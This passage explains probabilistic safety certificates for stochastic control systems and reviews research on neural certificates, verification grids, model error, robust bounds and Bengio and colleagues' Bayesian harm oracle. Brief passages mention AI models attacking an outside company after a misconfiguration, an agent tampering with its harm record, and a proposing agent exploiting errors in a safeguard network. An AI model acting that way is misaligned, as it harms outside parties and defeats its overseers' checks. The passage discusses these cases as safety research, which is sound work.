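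Lechner and colleagues explain that a proof needs a bound on the expected next score that certainly holds, while sampling gives only statistical bounds. The verifier therefore divides the possible disturbances into ranges, finds an upper limit on the next score in each range, and averages these limits, weighted by each range's probability. For example, if four ranges of gusts have probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, with next scores of at most 3, 4, 6 and 9, the expected next score is at most 5.25. Narrower ranges bring this figure closer to the true average. The upper limits come from interval arithmetic, which passes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer and tracks the lowest and highest values each unit could produce.

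To extend this from one state to all of them, the verifier lays a grid over the state space and tests a stricter condition at the grid points to account for the states between them. Every state lies within some distance τ of a grid point, and Lipschitz constants limit how much can change over that distance. (A function with Lipschitz constant 10 changes by at most 10 times the distance moved.) Let L_V, L_f and L_π be the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the dynamics and the policy.

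Moving a distance τ away from the grid point changes the controller's action by at most L_π τ. The state and action together then change by at most (1 + L_π)τ, the next state by at most L_f(1 + L_π)τ, and the next score by at most L_V L_f(1 + L_π)τ. The present score may also be lower than at the grid point, by up to L_V τ. The verifier therefore requires

E[V(next state)] < V(grid point) − τK, where K = L_V(L_f(1 + L_π) + 1).

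If the condition holds with this margin at the grid point, it holds without the margin at every state nearby. With L_V = 10 and the other two constants equal to 1, K is 30. A grid with τ = 0.001 then requires the score to fall by more than 0.03 on average at every grid point. If the average fall is only 0.01 at one of them, the verifier can't confirm the condition there until the grid is more than three times finer. Making it three times finer multiplies the number of points by 9 in two dimensions and by 59,049 in ten.

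For the initial and unsafe states, the verifier uses interval arithmetic to bound V over each whole cell. If every test passes, the procedure ends with a proof. Otherwise, the points that failed become new training examples, the learner adjusts both V and the policy, the verifier refines its grid, and the process repeats. If time runs out, the procedure returns "unknown".

Žikelić and colleagues tried this on three tasks with a three-hour limit. The highest success probabilities they certified were 93.3% for a linear system with limited control inputs, 92.1% for an inverted pendulum and 90.4% for steering between two obstacles. They also tested a simpler approach that first proves the system reaches its target and then checks what V implies about safety. It certified 83.4% and 47.9% on the first two tasks and failed on the third. All three systems have only two state variables, according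 to the extended version of the paper (2022).

A second experiment started from badly trained controllers. Verification failed on all three tasks when the researchers froze the controllers and trained only the certificates. When they trained the controllers too, they certified 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for the obstacle task, but the pendulum still failed. The counterexamples therefore improved the controllers as well as the certificates. The guarantee covers the retrained controller, which may behave differently from the original.

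*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) shows that a valid certificate can give a strictly better probability bound than first claimed when the decrease in its score is measured as a ratio instead of a difference. If a bounded score falls by a fixed amount on average, it also shrinks on average by at least some fixed factor γ < 1, so dividing the score by γ^t after t steps still leaves a supermartingale. If the system needs at least N steps to reach an unsafe state, the rescaled score must be at least β/γ^N when it gets there, which improves the bound from 1/β to γ^N/β. With β = 10, γ = 0.99 and N = 50, the bound falls from 10% to about 6%.

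### Near-certainty makes the function steep

A 90% success rate would be poor for most machines, but requiring a higher one makes the grid much harder to check. For p = 99.9999%, V has to rise from at most 1 on the initial states to at least a million on the unsafe ones. If these sets are half a unit apart, the Lipschitz constant L_V is at least about 2 million. The steepest part of V determines the margin everywhere, so the grid has to be extremely fine even where V is nearly flat.

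Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, solve this by training the network to represent the logarithm of the certificate. The logarithm only has to rise from 0 to 13.8, so over the same half unit the smallest possible Lipschitz constant is about 28. The one-step condition becomes

log E[exp(V(next state))] ≤ V(state) − ε.

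This condition is slightly harder to satisfy than one on the plain average of V, because the exponential gives more weight to high scores. But it is well suited to a grid, because if every possible next score changes by at most some amount, the left-hand side changes by no more than that amount. The relevant Lipschitz constant is therefore the logarithm's, which is small. The drone's best certificates had the same form. The function exp(15x²) reaches 3.27 million at the walls, while its logarithm reaches only 15.

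The second improvement is a tighter bound on the Lipschitz constants of the networks. Computing the smallest valid constant is intractable, so verifiers use an upper bound, typically found by multiplying the largest amplifications of each layer. This assumes that the worst cases in all the layers coincide, which they often don't. Badings and colleagues' method accounts for how much each unit matters to the next layer and uses the fact that a common activation function is the average of a straight line and an absolute value. In their tiny example network, multiplication gives 10 and their method gives 4, which is the exact constant.

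With both improvements, their loop certified 99.9999% on all four of their two-dimensional tasks, in at most about three minutes on average. Their own implementation of the older method reached 99.9% on the easiest task, 80% on the pendulum and on collision avoidance, and nothing on a harder version of the linear system. (A result counted as a success if at least eight of ten runs with different random seeds finished within half an hour.)

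High thresholds became difficult to reach again as the number of state variables grew. Of two tasks with three state variables, one passed at 99.9999%, while the other passed at 99.99% but failed at 99.9999%. In preliminary experiments with four variables and a 90-minute limit, five of ten runs succeeded at thresholds up to 99.99%.

### The cost of a grid

If a verifier divides each axis into 100 parts, it has 10⁴ cells to check in two dimensions, 10¹⁰ in five and 10²⁰ in ten. At a billion cells per second, five dimensions would take ten seconds and ten dimensions about 3,000 years. A drone that moves and turns freely in three-dimensional space has twelve state variables, and a language agent's context alone can contain many thousands of tokens. The disturbances need their own grid, so the amount of computation also grows with the number of independent sources of noise.

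Continuous time adds a different complication. A proof about a system sampled every tenth of a second does not cover what happens between the samples. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, gave the first method for training neural certificates with formal guarantees for noisy systems in continuous time. They replace the expected change over one step by the *infinitesimal generator*, the average rate at which the score changes:

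GV = Σ fᵢ ∂V/∂xᵢ + ½ Σ (ggᵀ)ᵢⱼ ∂²V/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ.

Here f describes the motion without noise and g the strength of the noise. The second derivatives appear because noise raises the average of a function that curves upwards, even when the noise pushes equally in both directions. For example, if V = x² and the noise has variance σ² per second, noise alone raises the average of V by σ² per second.

Bounds on second derivatives are loose, so the verifier often can't confirm the condition in a large cell. It then halves the cell along every axis, which gives 4 smaller cells in two dimensions and 1,024 in ten. Neustroev and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum with a neural controller and on a pair of randomly fluctuating quantities called a geometric Brownian motion. Both systems are two-dimensional, and verification took about 15 to 21 seconds on average.

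*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) goes further by combining training and verification. Its loss function adds up guaranteed bounds on the worst violation in each cell, instead of using values at sample points, so when the loss reaches zero the network is already a valid certificate. During training, the program repeatedly splits the cells with the largest violations and merges neighbouring cells that pass comfortably, which concentrates computation where the condition is hardest to confirm.

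The researchers compared their program with the earlier one on geometric Brownian motions with more and more variables, requiring a 95% success probability each time.

| State variables | Cells, Kong and colleagues | Time | Cells, earlier method | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds | 92,911 | 54 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes | 434,186 | out of memory |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes | not attempted | |
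| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours | not attempted | |

In five dimensions, a uniform grid with 100 cells per axis would have needed 10 billion cells, far more than the adaptive grid. The adaptive grid's cell count still grew by a factor of 5 to 12 with each new variable. If it kept growing sixfold, ten variables would need about 2.7 billion cells. For the two-dimensional pendulum, the new method used fewer cells than the old one but took longer, 423 seconds compared with 129.

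These tests used a fixed system. When Kong and colleagues trained a controller together with the certificate, the largest systems had three state variables. One was a model of the XV-15, a NASA aircraft with tilting rotors, which had to change safely from near-hovering to forward flight despite random disturbances. Certifying a 95% probability of success took almost 23 hours. The controller succeeded in every simulation, so the true probability may be well above 95%.

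### Thousands of variables, if more is always worse

The work grows exponentially with dimension when cells are checked without using any knowledge of how the variables interact, but the theory does not require this growth. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) use such knowledge to certify a network of 13,659 coupled oscillators, laid out like a large power grid, in 787 seconds on average.

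A system is *monotone* if raising any variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. Road traffic is roughly monotone in some standard models, since more cars on one stretch never lead to fewer cars elsewhere a moment later. Suppose a ring road has 1,000 segments. At each step, a segment's new density is half its current density, plus a fifth of the density of the segment behind it, plus an inflow between 0 and 3. Every segment starts with a density of at most 5, and a density above 40 is unacceptable.

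Checking one state is enough to prove that this road stays acceptable forever. If every segment has density 10 and every inflow is at its maximum, each new density is 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. By monotonicity, any state with all densities at or below 10 leads to another such state. The certificate is the highest density on the road, and the argument works equally well for a million segments. A grid over this road's state space with 100 cells per axis would have 10²⁰⁰⁰ cells.

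Alavi and colleagues prove that a safe monotone system has a monotone certificate if raising any variable in an unsafe state leaves the state unsafe. The highest possible next score in a box of states then comes from the top corner with the highest input, so the checker can test the box at its corners without a Lipschitz margin. The researchers train a neural network that is monotone by construction, and they need only a simulator of the system, not its equations.

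The 13,659-oscillator network required 13,666 calls to the simulator. In tests on models of interacting populations, the method needed 9 calls for two variables and 107 for a hundred, while two competing methods failed with three or more variables. The accompanying theorem on the number of calls explains this slow growth, but only under the assumption that the number of boxes needed to cover the relevant sets does not grow with dimension.

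The unsafe set must also have the right shape. The drone's corridor doesn't, because both walls are dangerous and moving right from the left-hand wall makes the drone safer. Systems in which some variables suppress others aren't monotone. Alavi and colleagues note that one can embed any system in a larger monotone one, but such an embedding typically tracks an upper and a lower limit for each variable, and these limits may drift too far apart to prove anything.

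The guarantees are worst-case and involve no probabilities. In a traffic model with 1,000 segments, the certificate covers every sequence of inputs within a fixed range. The oscillator networks appear to be control problems, in which a learned controller chooses the inputs. Neither result covers a system with Gaussian noise, because Gaussian noise is unbounded.

The same saving does not obviously carry over to supermartingales. For the ring road, it was enough to show that no state below a certain level leads to a state above it, and one large box could establish that. A supermartingale condition compares the expected next score with the present score at every state. Monotonicity still places the highest expected next score at the box's top corner. But the present score may be as low as its value at the bottom corner, so the box passes only if the score falls on average by more than it varies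 across the box. Large boxes will usually fail that test, and with small ones the number of boxes again grows exponentially with the number of variables. The result for 13,659 variables is strong evidence against a general dimension barrier for safety proofs, but only weak evidence that probabilistic certificates can reach such sizes.

### Giving up the exhaustive check

Another way to handle high-dimensional systems is to stop checking every state. In *SCORE*, Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026) applied a statistical check to a system with 500 densely interacting variables. They report that exhaustive methods typically fail beyond about 20 variables. Their system has no noise, and the goal is to show that it settles to an equilibrium from anywhere in a given region. This follows if a Lyapunov function V falls along every path, so its rate of change must be negative at every state in the region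 except the equilibrium.

SCORE searches for the worst state in the region instead of covering the region with cells. Many random walkers start at scattered points and climb towards states where the rate of change is higher, with added noise so that they don't all get stuck on small peaks. The program divides the walkers into batches and records the highest value in each batch. It then uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the largest likely flood from yearly records, to estimate the highest value anywhere in the region. If the upper confidence limit for that estimate is below zero, the program accepts the region.

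The 500-dimensional test used a nominal confidence level of 99.99%. This is confidence in the check, not the chance that a noisy system stays in or leaves an acceptable set. It depends on two assumptions, that the walkers explored long enough and that the highest peak has a regular shape. A good statistical fit can't establish the first, because the data would not show a narrow peak that no walker found. Zanotta and colleagues therefore call the result a conditional statistical certificate.

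Kong and colleagues make a similar trade for systems with noise. After training a network in the usual way, they readjust its last layer so that the certificate's conditions hold at a million randomly chosen states. This took 94 seconds for a geometric Brownian motion with ten variables. With a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹, the probability that a randomly chosen state violates the conditions is then at most 0.00013. The number of samples needed for such a bound doesn't depend on the system's dimension.

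In ten dimensions, a set that fills only 0.00013 of the volume can still be wide. If the samples are uniform, the exceptional set could be a cube 41% as wide as the state space along every axis, since 0.41¹⁰ is about 0.00013. A system's score may rise on average while it passes through this cube, and Ville's inequality then gives no bound. In the random walk, a violation at level 10 alone raised the true risk by nearly half. Kong and colleagues state that their probability bound holds only if the conditions also hold in the exceptional set.

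### Certificates written by language models

A language model can take the learner's place, because a solver checks each candidate regardless of how it was produced. The model reads the equations and the specification and proposes a formula for V. If the solver finds a state that violates a condition, it returns that state as a counterexample, and the model proposes another formula. BarrierBench, a 2025 benchmark of 100 dynamical systems, tests language models on this task.

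The usual checker is an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values of the variables satisfy a set of formulas. Here the formulas describe a violation of the certificate's conditions, so the certificate is proved valid if no values satisfy them. Badings and colleagues observe that such solvers don't scale to large neural networks. Kong and colleagues observe that they slow down as dimensions increase and that some report false counterexamples. A language model may ease the first problem by proposing a short formula in place of a network. The formula exp(15x²), for example, has one number to choose, while the certificate networks of Žikelić and colleagues have about 17,000 weights and biases.

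A good formula can also make a grid unnecessary. Suppose ten drones fly down ten corridors, and the gusts that hit them may be correlated in any way. The state has ten variables, and it is unacceptable for any drone to touch a wall. A proposer that notices the structure might suggest adding up the drones' separate scores:

V = exp(15x₁²) + … + exp(15x₁₀²).

Expected values add even when the quantities are correlated, so the expected total rises by at most 10 × 0.264 = 2.64 per step. The total starts at 10 and is at least 3.27 million when a drone reaches a wall. The chance that any drone touches a wall within 100 steps is therefore at most (10 + 264)/3.27 million, or about 8 in 100,000. This method requires checking only one inequality in one variable, which is the same for every drone, while a uniform grid would have had 10²⁰ cells.

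One could write this argument in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A language model can write both the formula and the Lean proof, and an error in either makes the proof fail to compile. The model then does part of the checking as well as the search for a formula, because checking that an inequality holds everywhere requires searching for a proof, and a grid is a brute-force way to do that.

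The help is greatest when there is a pattern to find. If the controller is a neural network with thousands of weights and no simple description, the checker must still bound the network's output at every state, again using intervals and cells, even when the formula for V is clever. Lean also proves only the statement it is given. If a language model leaves out one of the walls when translating the specification into Lean, the proof will compile even though the drone may hit that wall.

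## What must be known about the dynamics and the noise?

A valid check shows that V meets its conditions under a given transition kernel, but not that the kernel describes the real machine. Most certificates assume six things: the state captures all the history that matters, the engineers know the kernel, the kernel stays the same over time, the noise has the distribution they think it has, the controller can observe the state, and nobody is choosing inputs to make the system fail. For example, *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the dynamics and control rule don't change over time, that the controller acts only on accurate information about the current state, and that the noise follows Brownian motion.

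### When an assumption fails

In the random walk used earlier, the level rises with probability 0.4 at each step, and the chance of ever reaching level 20 is 0.03%. Suppose instead that moves come in runs, so that the probability of a rise is 0.7 after a rise and 0.2 after a fall. Rises still make up 40% of all moves, so an engineer who records only the level would fit the same kernel as before. But the true chance of reaching level 20 is now 5.9%, nearly 200 times the certified figure. Adding the direction of the last move to the state fixes this, but the engineer has to know that the direction matters.

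The kernel may also change as parts wear out. If the probability of a rise starts at 0.4 and grows by 0.0001 with every step, it is only 0.41 after 100 steps, and a short test would probably miss the change. After 1,000 steps it is 0.5, and the walk then starts to drift upwards. Its average level reaches 20 at around step 2,100. When engineers can predict the change, they can add a clock to the state and certify the system as usual. An unpredictable change, such as a software update, requires a new kernel and a new certificate.

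A certificate can be most misleading when the noise model is wrong about rare, large disturbances. The drone in its corridor has a certified risk of about 8 in a million over 100 steps if the gusts are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. Suppose instead that one gust in 1,000 pushes the drone 1.5 metres and the rest are slightly weaker than before, with the mean and standard deviation unchanged. One large gust almost always puts the drone into a wall, so the risk over 100 steps is about 9.5%, more than 10,000 times the certified bound. An engineer who recorded 1,000 gusts would have a 37% chance of seeing no large ones.

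The certificate exp(15x²) fails here because its expected next value depends on how rare large gusts are. The certificate x² gave a much weaker bound earlier, 63%, but that bound is correct for both kinds of noise because the expected next value of x² depends only on the mean and variance of the gusts.

The drone's certificate also assumes that the controller corrects the true offset. If the position sensor reads one metre too far to the left, the controller steers towards a point one metre to the right of the centre line, where the wall is. The drone will almost certainly collide within 100 steps. Engineers can include the sensor's error in the state, but then they need a model of how that error behaves.

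### How errors in the kernel add up

The random walk shows how sensitive a bound can be to one number.

| True probability of a rise | Chance of ever reaching level 20 |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.03% |
| 0.41 | 0.07% |
| 0.43 | 0.36% |
| 0.45 | 1.8% |
| 0.48 | 20% |
| 0.50 | 100% |

If the true probability is 0.41 instead of the assumed 0.40, the risk more than doubles, and if it is 0.45, the risk is 60 times as large. At 0.45, the old score 1.5^x rises by 4.2% on average at each step, so it is no longer a certificate. Estimating the probability well enough to separate 0.40 from 0.45 by three standard errors takes about 900 observed moves, while separating 0.40 from 0.41 takes about 22,000.

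A general rule covers every kind of error. Suppose that, for every acceptable state and every set of possible next states, the model's probability of moving into that set is within ε of the true probability. If we scale V so that β = 1 and then cap it at 1, it is still a certificate for the model, because capping cannot raise the expected next score or leave it above 1.

Replacing the model's kernel with the true one can now raise the expected next score by at most ε. The worst case moves a probability of ε from states that score 0 to states that score 1. V is therefore a certificate for the real system with slack ε, and the earlier rule for slack gives

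P(exit within T steps) ≤ V(x₀) + εT.

In general, this rule can't be improved by much. If the real system has an unmodelled chance ε of jumping straight out of the acceptable set at each step, those jumps alone cause an exit within T steps with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^T, which is close to εT when εT is small. But the rule can be very loose for particular errors. With ε = 0.05, it is vacuous after 20 steps because εT = 1, yet a walk that rises with probability 0.45 has only about a 1 in 9 million chance of reaching level 20 by then. In that case, the error changes only the direction of a single move, so it can't carry the walk far.

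For the drone, the rule adds 100ε to the bound, so ε must be below about 8 in 100 million to add no more than another 8 in a million. If an event never occurs in n independent observations, the 95% upper confidence bound on its probability is about 3/n. Ruling out an unmodelled type of gust at that level would therefore take about 36 million recorded gusts. A certificate's computed failure probability can easily be far smaller than the data behind the model can support.

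When the model describes the wrong environment, ε can be close to 1. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines incidents in which the prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the AI models to real systems. A kernel built from that description would have given zero probability to an attack on an outside company.

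### Certificates for a range of parameters

If engineers know the form of the kernel but not its exact numbers, they can look for a certificate that tolerates some error in those numbers. For the random walk, V(x) = r^x is valid whenever the probability of a rise is at most 1/(1 + r). The tightest certificate, with r = 1.5, is valid only for probabilities up to 0.4, which leaves no room for error. With r = 1.2, the limit rises to about 0.4545, and the bound becomes 2.6%.

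*Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) automates the search for such certificates. The method treats the unknown parameters as extra state variables that never change, so a certificate is a function V(s, u) of the state s and the parameters u. V must meet the usual conditions for every u in a given range. In the random walk, ((1 − p)/p)^x is a martingale for each rise probability p. If p can be anything up to 0.45, this certificate bounds the risk at 1.8%, which is the true risk at p = 0.45.

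The method requires the parameters to stay fixed during a run. If p changed halfway through, the score ((1 − p)/p)^x could jump even if the level stayed the same. The simpler score 1.2^x doesn't contain p, so its bound holds even if p changes at every step, as long as p never exceeds 0.4545. Mallik and Žikelić's controllers may depend on the parameters, and engineers can use such a controller only if they can measure those parameters. The search also assumes that the kernel is a polynomial in the state, the action, the parameters and some random variables, and that the engineers know the averages of the powers of those variables.

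The only tests so far involve one-dimensional random walks with one or two unknown parameters. For each of three variants, the program with the better of two solvers took about two minutes or less to classify at least 80% of the parameter range as meeting or violating the specification. For one variant, it couldn't classify 87.5% of the range within 15 minutes.

One of the paper's illustrations is wrong as printed. A controller adds between 0 and 0.6 to a walk's level at each step, and the certificate is meant to prove that the level stays at or below 90 with probability at least 10%, whatever the controller does. But for one of the parameter values in the range, a controller that always adds 0.6 raises the level by 0.1 per step on average, so the walk almost always passes 90. The score increases with the level, so it rises too, and the certificate is invalid.

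### Sets of possible noise distributions

The shape of the noise distribution may also be unknown, and a few parameters may not be enough to describe it. *Distributionally robust* methods require the certificate's conditions to hold for every noise distribution in a set. The set often contains all distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of a nominal one. In its simplest form, this distance is the least average distance that probability mass must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

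*Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (Chen, Li et al., 2025) treats the problem as a game. At each step the controller picks an input, and the environment responds with any noise distribution within a distance θ of the nominal one. The environment may choose a different distribution each time, so the resulting bound also covers noise that changes over time, as long as its distribution stays within θ of the nominal one.

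Their certificate v is at most 1 on the acceptable set and at most 0 outside it. In the simplest case, if the worst-case expected value of v falls by at most c per step, the system stays inside for T steps with probability at least v(x₀) − cT. This restates the rule for slack as a lower bound on the probability of staying inside, instead of an upper bound on the probability of leaving.

One case study compared robust controllers with ones designed for a known noise distribution. Across five groups of parameters, the robust controllers reached the target without leaving the safe region with an average probability of nearly 96%. For the others, the probability was between 66% and 93%.

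The size of the set of distributions matters most when the certified risk is very small. If one gust in 1,000 changes from almost nothing to a 1.5-metre push, probability moves by an average of only 0.001 × 1.5 metres, or 1.5 millimetres. A set of that radius around the drone's Gaussian noise includes distributions with a risk of about 9.5% over 100 steps, so no certificate for the whole set can guarantee a lower risk. Chen and colleagues assume that disturbances are bounded. If the engineers knew that such gusts were impossible, the bound would exclude them.

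Engineers can choose the radius from data. *Distributionally Robust Planning with L₁ Adaptive Control* (2026) derives the radius for uncertainty about the environment from bounds on how far a finite sample is likely to be from the true distribution. Uncertainty again grows in proportion to the horizon. According to *Distributionally Robust Density Control with Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2024), a radius of ε for the noise at each step becomes Nε for a sequence of N independent steps.

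### Learning from data, with a stated confidence

Other methods use observations of the system directly. In *Data-Driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates*, Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021) sampled trajectories from a room-temperature system whose dynamics they treated as unknown. They verified, with a confidence level fixed in advance, that the temperature would stay in a comfortable range for a finite time. *Data-Driven Safety Verification using Barrier Certificates and Matrix Zonotopes* (2025) describes a related approach that defines a set of possible transition kernels and works with the whole set.

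These methods must estimate the expected next score without knowing the distribution behind it. *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (2021) replaces the expectation with a sample average and adds an error margin based on Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds how far the average is likely to be from the expectation.

Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, warn that some earlier proofs that use Chebyshev's inequality need further justification. The inequality applies to a function chosen before seeing the data, but a search program chooses V because it does well on the data. The sample average for that V is therefore likely to look better than the true average. In the same way, if 1,000 people each toss a fair coin ten times, at least one of them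 will probably get ten heads, even though that person's coin is no better than the others.

Wu and colleagues assume that the dynamics are known and only the noise distribution is unknown. Their main method looks for a function h that is positive in part of the acceptable set, such that none of the sampled disturbances can move the system out of that positive region. If h has m adjustable coefficients, the number of samples M is at least

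(2/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + m),

and the search finds a positive region, then with confidence 1 − δ the system stays in it for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^k. Suppose h has ten coefficients and the goal is a 99% chance of staying inside for 100 steps, with a confidence of 99.9999%. Then ε has to be about 0.0001, and the method needs about 476,000 samples.

A second theorem in the same paper allows more kinds of functions but needs about 7.2 million samples for the same ε, δ and number of coefficients. Its guarantee covers only one step from one state chosen in advance. Such guarantees can't simply be combined to cover several steps, because a dataset that is reliable for almost any particular state may still be misleading for a few, and the system may move into one of those.

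Both theorems assume that the samples are independent and come from the same distribution as the disturbances that will later act on the system. For unknown stochastic differential equations, Wang and colleagues use Bayesian inference to estimate both the system's motion and the strength of the noise, then design the controller for the estimated system. They still assume that the noise is Brownian, so their method could not learn about the drone's rare 1.5-metre gusts from any amount of data.

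### Relying on the most cautious plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* how to limit the risk of an action when the true theory of the world is unknown. A theory is a probability distribution over whole sequences of observations, so the method doesn't need a state that captures all relevant history. Each theory starts with a prior probability, and Bayes' rule raises the probability of theories that predicted the observations well. Each theory also gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm.

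The average of these harm probabilities can be dangerously low. If nine equally plausible theories predict no harm and the tenth predicts certain harm, the average is 10%, but the true risk is 100% if the tenth theory is right. Bengio and colleagues therefore take the highest harm probability among the plausible theories. It is hard to define "plausible" so that the true theory almost certainly qualifies.

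Their solution uses Ville's inequality. Let W be 1 divided by the current probability of the true theory. W equals 1 plus the sum of the rival theories' odds against the true one. Under the true theory those odds never rise on average, so W is a supermartingale. For example, suppose a coin is fair and a rival theory gives heads a probability of 0.7. Each head multiplies the rival's odds by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 and each tail by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and these average to 1.

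If the true theory has prior probability p, then W starts at 1/p, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/(δp) is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability always stays above δp. When all the theories are ranked from most to least probable, the set of plausible theories contains each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δp, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always in the set, and the highest harm probability that any theory in the set assigns is at least as high as the true one, at every moment and for every proposed action.

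The bound requires a countable list of theories that includes the true one with a prior above zero. If the true theory is missing, there may be no plausible theory that predicts the harm. Someone also has to choose α without knowing p, the prior of the true theory. Because α has to be very small, the method must consider very improbable theories. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 1%, α has to be below about 1 in 100,000, so even a theory with a probability of 0.001% could block an action.

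Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound that is easier to compute. It multiplies each theory's probability by its harm probability, takes the largest product and divides it by δp. This bound is often vacuous because it exceeds 1. In the same example, a theory with a probability of 50% and a harm probability of 0.1% gives a bound of about 51. If the observations are independent draws from one distribution and no two theories are identical, the division is unnecessary. With enough data, the theory with the largest product then gives a harm probability at least as high as the true one, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

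A test of the idea used a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which explodes if a single payout is too high. The agent doesn't know which of 1,024 theories about the reward pattern is true. When α was close to 0, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. When α was close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. In between, it performed about as well as a safeguard that simply averaged over the theories.

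The safeguard limits the risk of each action separately, so the total risk still builds up over a long episode. An agent could also tamper with the record of harm. The theory that predicts actual harm and the theory that predicts recorded harm fit the data equally well until the record first fails, so both remain in the plausible set until then if α is small enough. The safeguard can then block the first act of tampering if the theory of actual harm counts tampering as harmful.

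Nobody can yet compute these probabilities for realistic sets of theories. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate them, but note that the network would make errors that the agent proposing the actions might learn to exploit.

### When an opponent chooses the inputs

An average over disturbances makes sense when the disturbances don't depend on the harm they would do. If an opponent chooses some input a to the system at each step, the one-step condition becomes

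E[V(next state) | state, a] ≤ V(state) for every input a that the opponent could choose.

The expectation now averages only over chance, not over inputs. The proof of Ville's inequality still works, even if the opponent adapts to everything that has happened so far, because the condition holds whatever the opponent chooses next. In Chen and colleagues' game, the same change happens gradually as θ increases. The condition averages over the nominal noise when θ is 0, and depends only on the most harmful disturbance when θ is large enough.

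Even an opponent with limited influence can make a bound useless. Suppose an opponent controls a randomly selected tenth of the random walk's steps and always chooses a rise. This raises the probability of a rise to 0.46 and the chance of ever reaching level 20 from 0.03% to 4%. If the opponent controls one step in six, the probability of a rise is 0.5 and the walk is certain to reach level 20 eventually, so every valid bound on the chance of reaching it is vacuous.

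The opponent can also keep trying, and if each attempt has the same nonzero chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds approaches certainty. A bound is useful only if the number of attempts is limited or each attack is less likely to succeed than the last.

A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has about 10^470 possible prompts of 100 tokens, and the condition has to hold for all of them. A prompt that ordinary users would type once in a billion conversations hardly affects an average, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. Engineers can make the condition easier to meet by restricting which inputs reach the system.

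Learning from data doesn't remove the problem an attacker creates. The sampling guarantees of Wu and colleagues no longer apply, because the attacker's inputs don't come from the distribution that produced the samples. The Bayesian bound for observations that aren't independent can still hold, since its theories may describe the attacker too, but only if one of them correctly predicts how the attacker will behave.

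## Can a bound hold forever, or only for a limited time?

Even with a correct kernel and no opponent, a certificate may be able to cover only a limited number of steps. The docking robot's bound holds for all time because the robot never leaves the dock once it enters.

### A part that the process never leaves

Tkachev and Abate (2012) prove a formal version of this observation in *Characterization and Computation of Infinite-Horizon Specifications over Markov Processes*. They call a set *absorbing* if, from any state in the set, the process is still in the set at the next step with probability 1. Under two conditions explained below, some starting state has a positive chance of staying in the acceptable set forever if and only if the acceptable set contains a nonempty absorbing subset.

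When there are finitely many states, the largest such subset can be found by deletion. The procedure first deletes every acceptable state from which the process can leave the set in one step. It then deletes every state from which the process can enter a deleted state in one step, and repeats this until there are no more to delete. For the docking robot, this deletes the margin and then the middle of the lane, leaving the dock. For the patrolling robot, it deletes every state.

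If the chance of leaving within m steps is at least some ε > 0 from every acceptable state, the process is certain to leave eventually. It survives the first m steps with probability at most 1 − ε. The same bound applies to each later block of m steps, whichever acceptable state the process starts the block in, so it survives n blocks with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which goes to zero as n grows. For the patrolling robot, the condition holds with m = 2 and ε = 0.001. A thousand steps make 500 blocks, so the robot's chance of leaving by then is at least 39%, compared with an actual chance of 63%.

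A suitable m and ε exist whenever there is no absorbing subset, provided that the acceptable set is closed and bounded and that a small change in the state only slightly changes the distribution of the next state (*weak continuity*). To see why, let Aₙ be the set of states from which the process is certain to stay inside the acceptable set for n steps. These sets shrink as n grows, and the states common to all of them form the largest absorbing subset. If there is no absorbing subset, no state belongs to them all, and the two conditions then imply that one of the sets, Aₘ, is empty. The process can therefore exit within m steps from every acceptable state, and the same conditions ensure that the probability of this is at least some ε > 0 that doesn't depend on the starting state.

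The random walk used earlier shows what goes wrong when the set is unbounded. Enough rises in a row would take the walk from any level to 20, so the levels below 20 contain no absorbing subset. Yet the walk stays below 20 forever with probability 99.97%. From level −1,000 it needs at least 1,020 steps to reach 20, and from lower levels even more, so no single m works for every level. A process that drifts away without limit keeps reaching states from which exit is less likely.

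A bounded set that isn't closed allows a similar escape, as one of Tkachev and Abate's examples shows. In a simple version, each step multiplies the current position by a fresh random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The acceptable positions lie between −1 and 1, excluding 0. The next step can leave this range from any acceptable position, so there is no absorbing subset. But the square of the position is a martingale, so a process that starts at 0.01 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever going past 1 or −1. Instead, it moves towards 0, where the noise vanishes. Adding 0 back to the set provides the absorbing subset that the theorem requires.

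### Putting a floor under the random walk

Many real quantities can't fall forever. A queue, for example, can't have fewer than zero people. Suppose the random walk has a floor at level 0, where it stays put with probability 0.6 and rises with probability 0.4. Everything else is as before. The acceptable set now has only 20 levels, and the walk can reach level 20 from any of them with at most 20 rises in a row, so it is certain to get there eventually.

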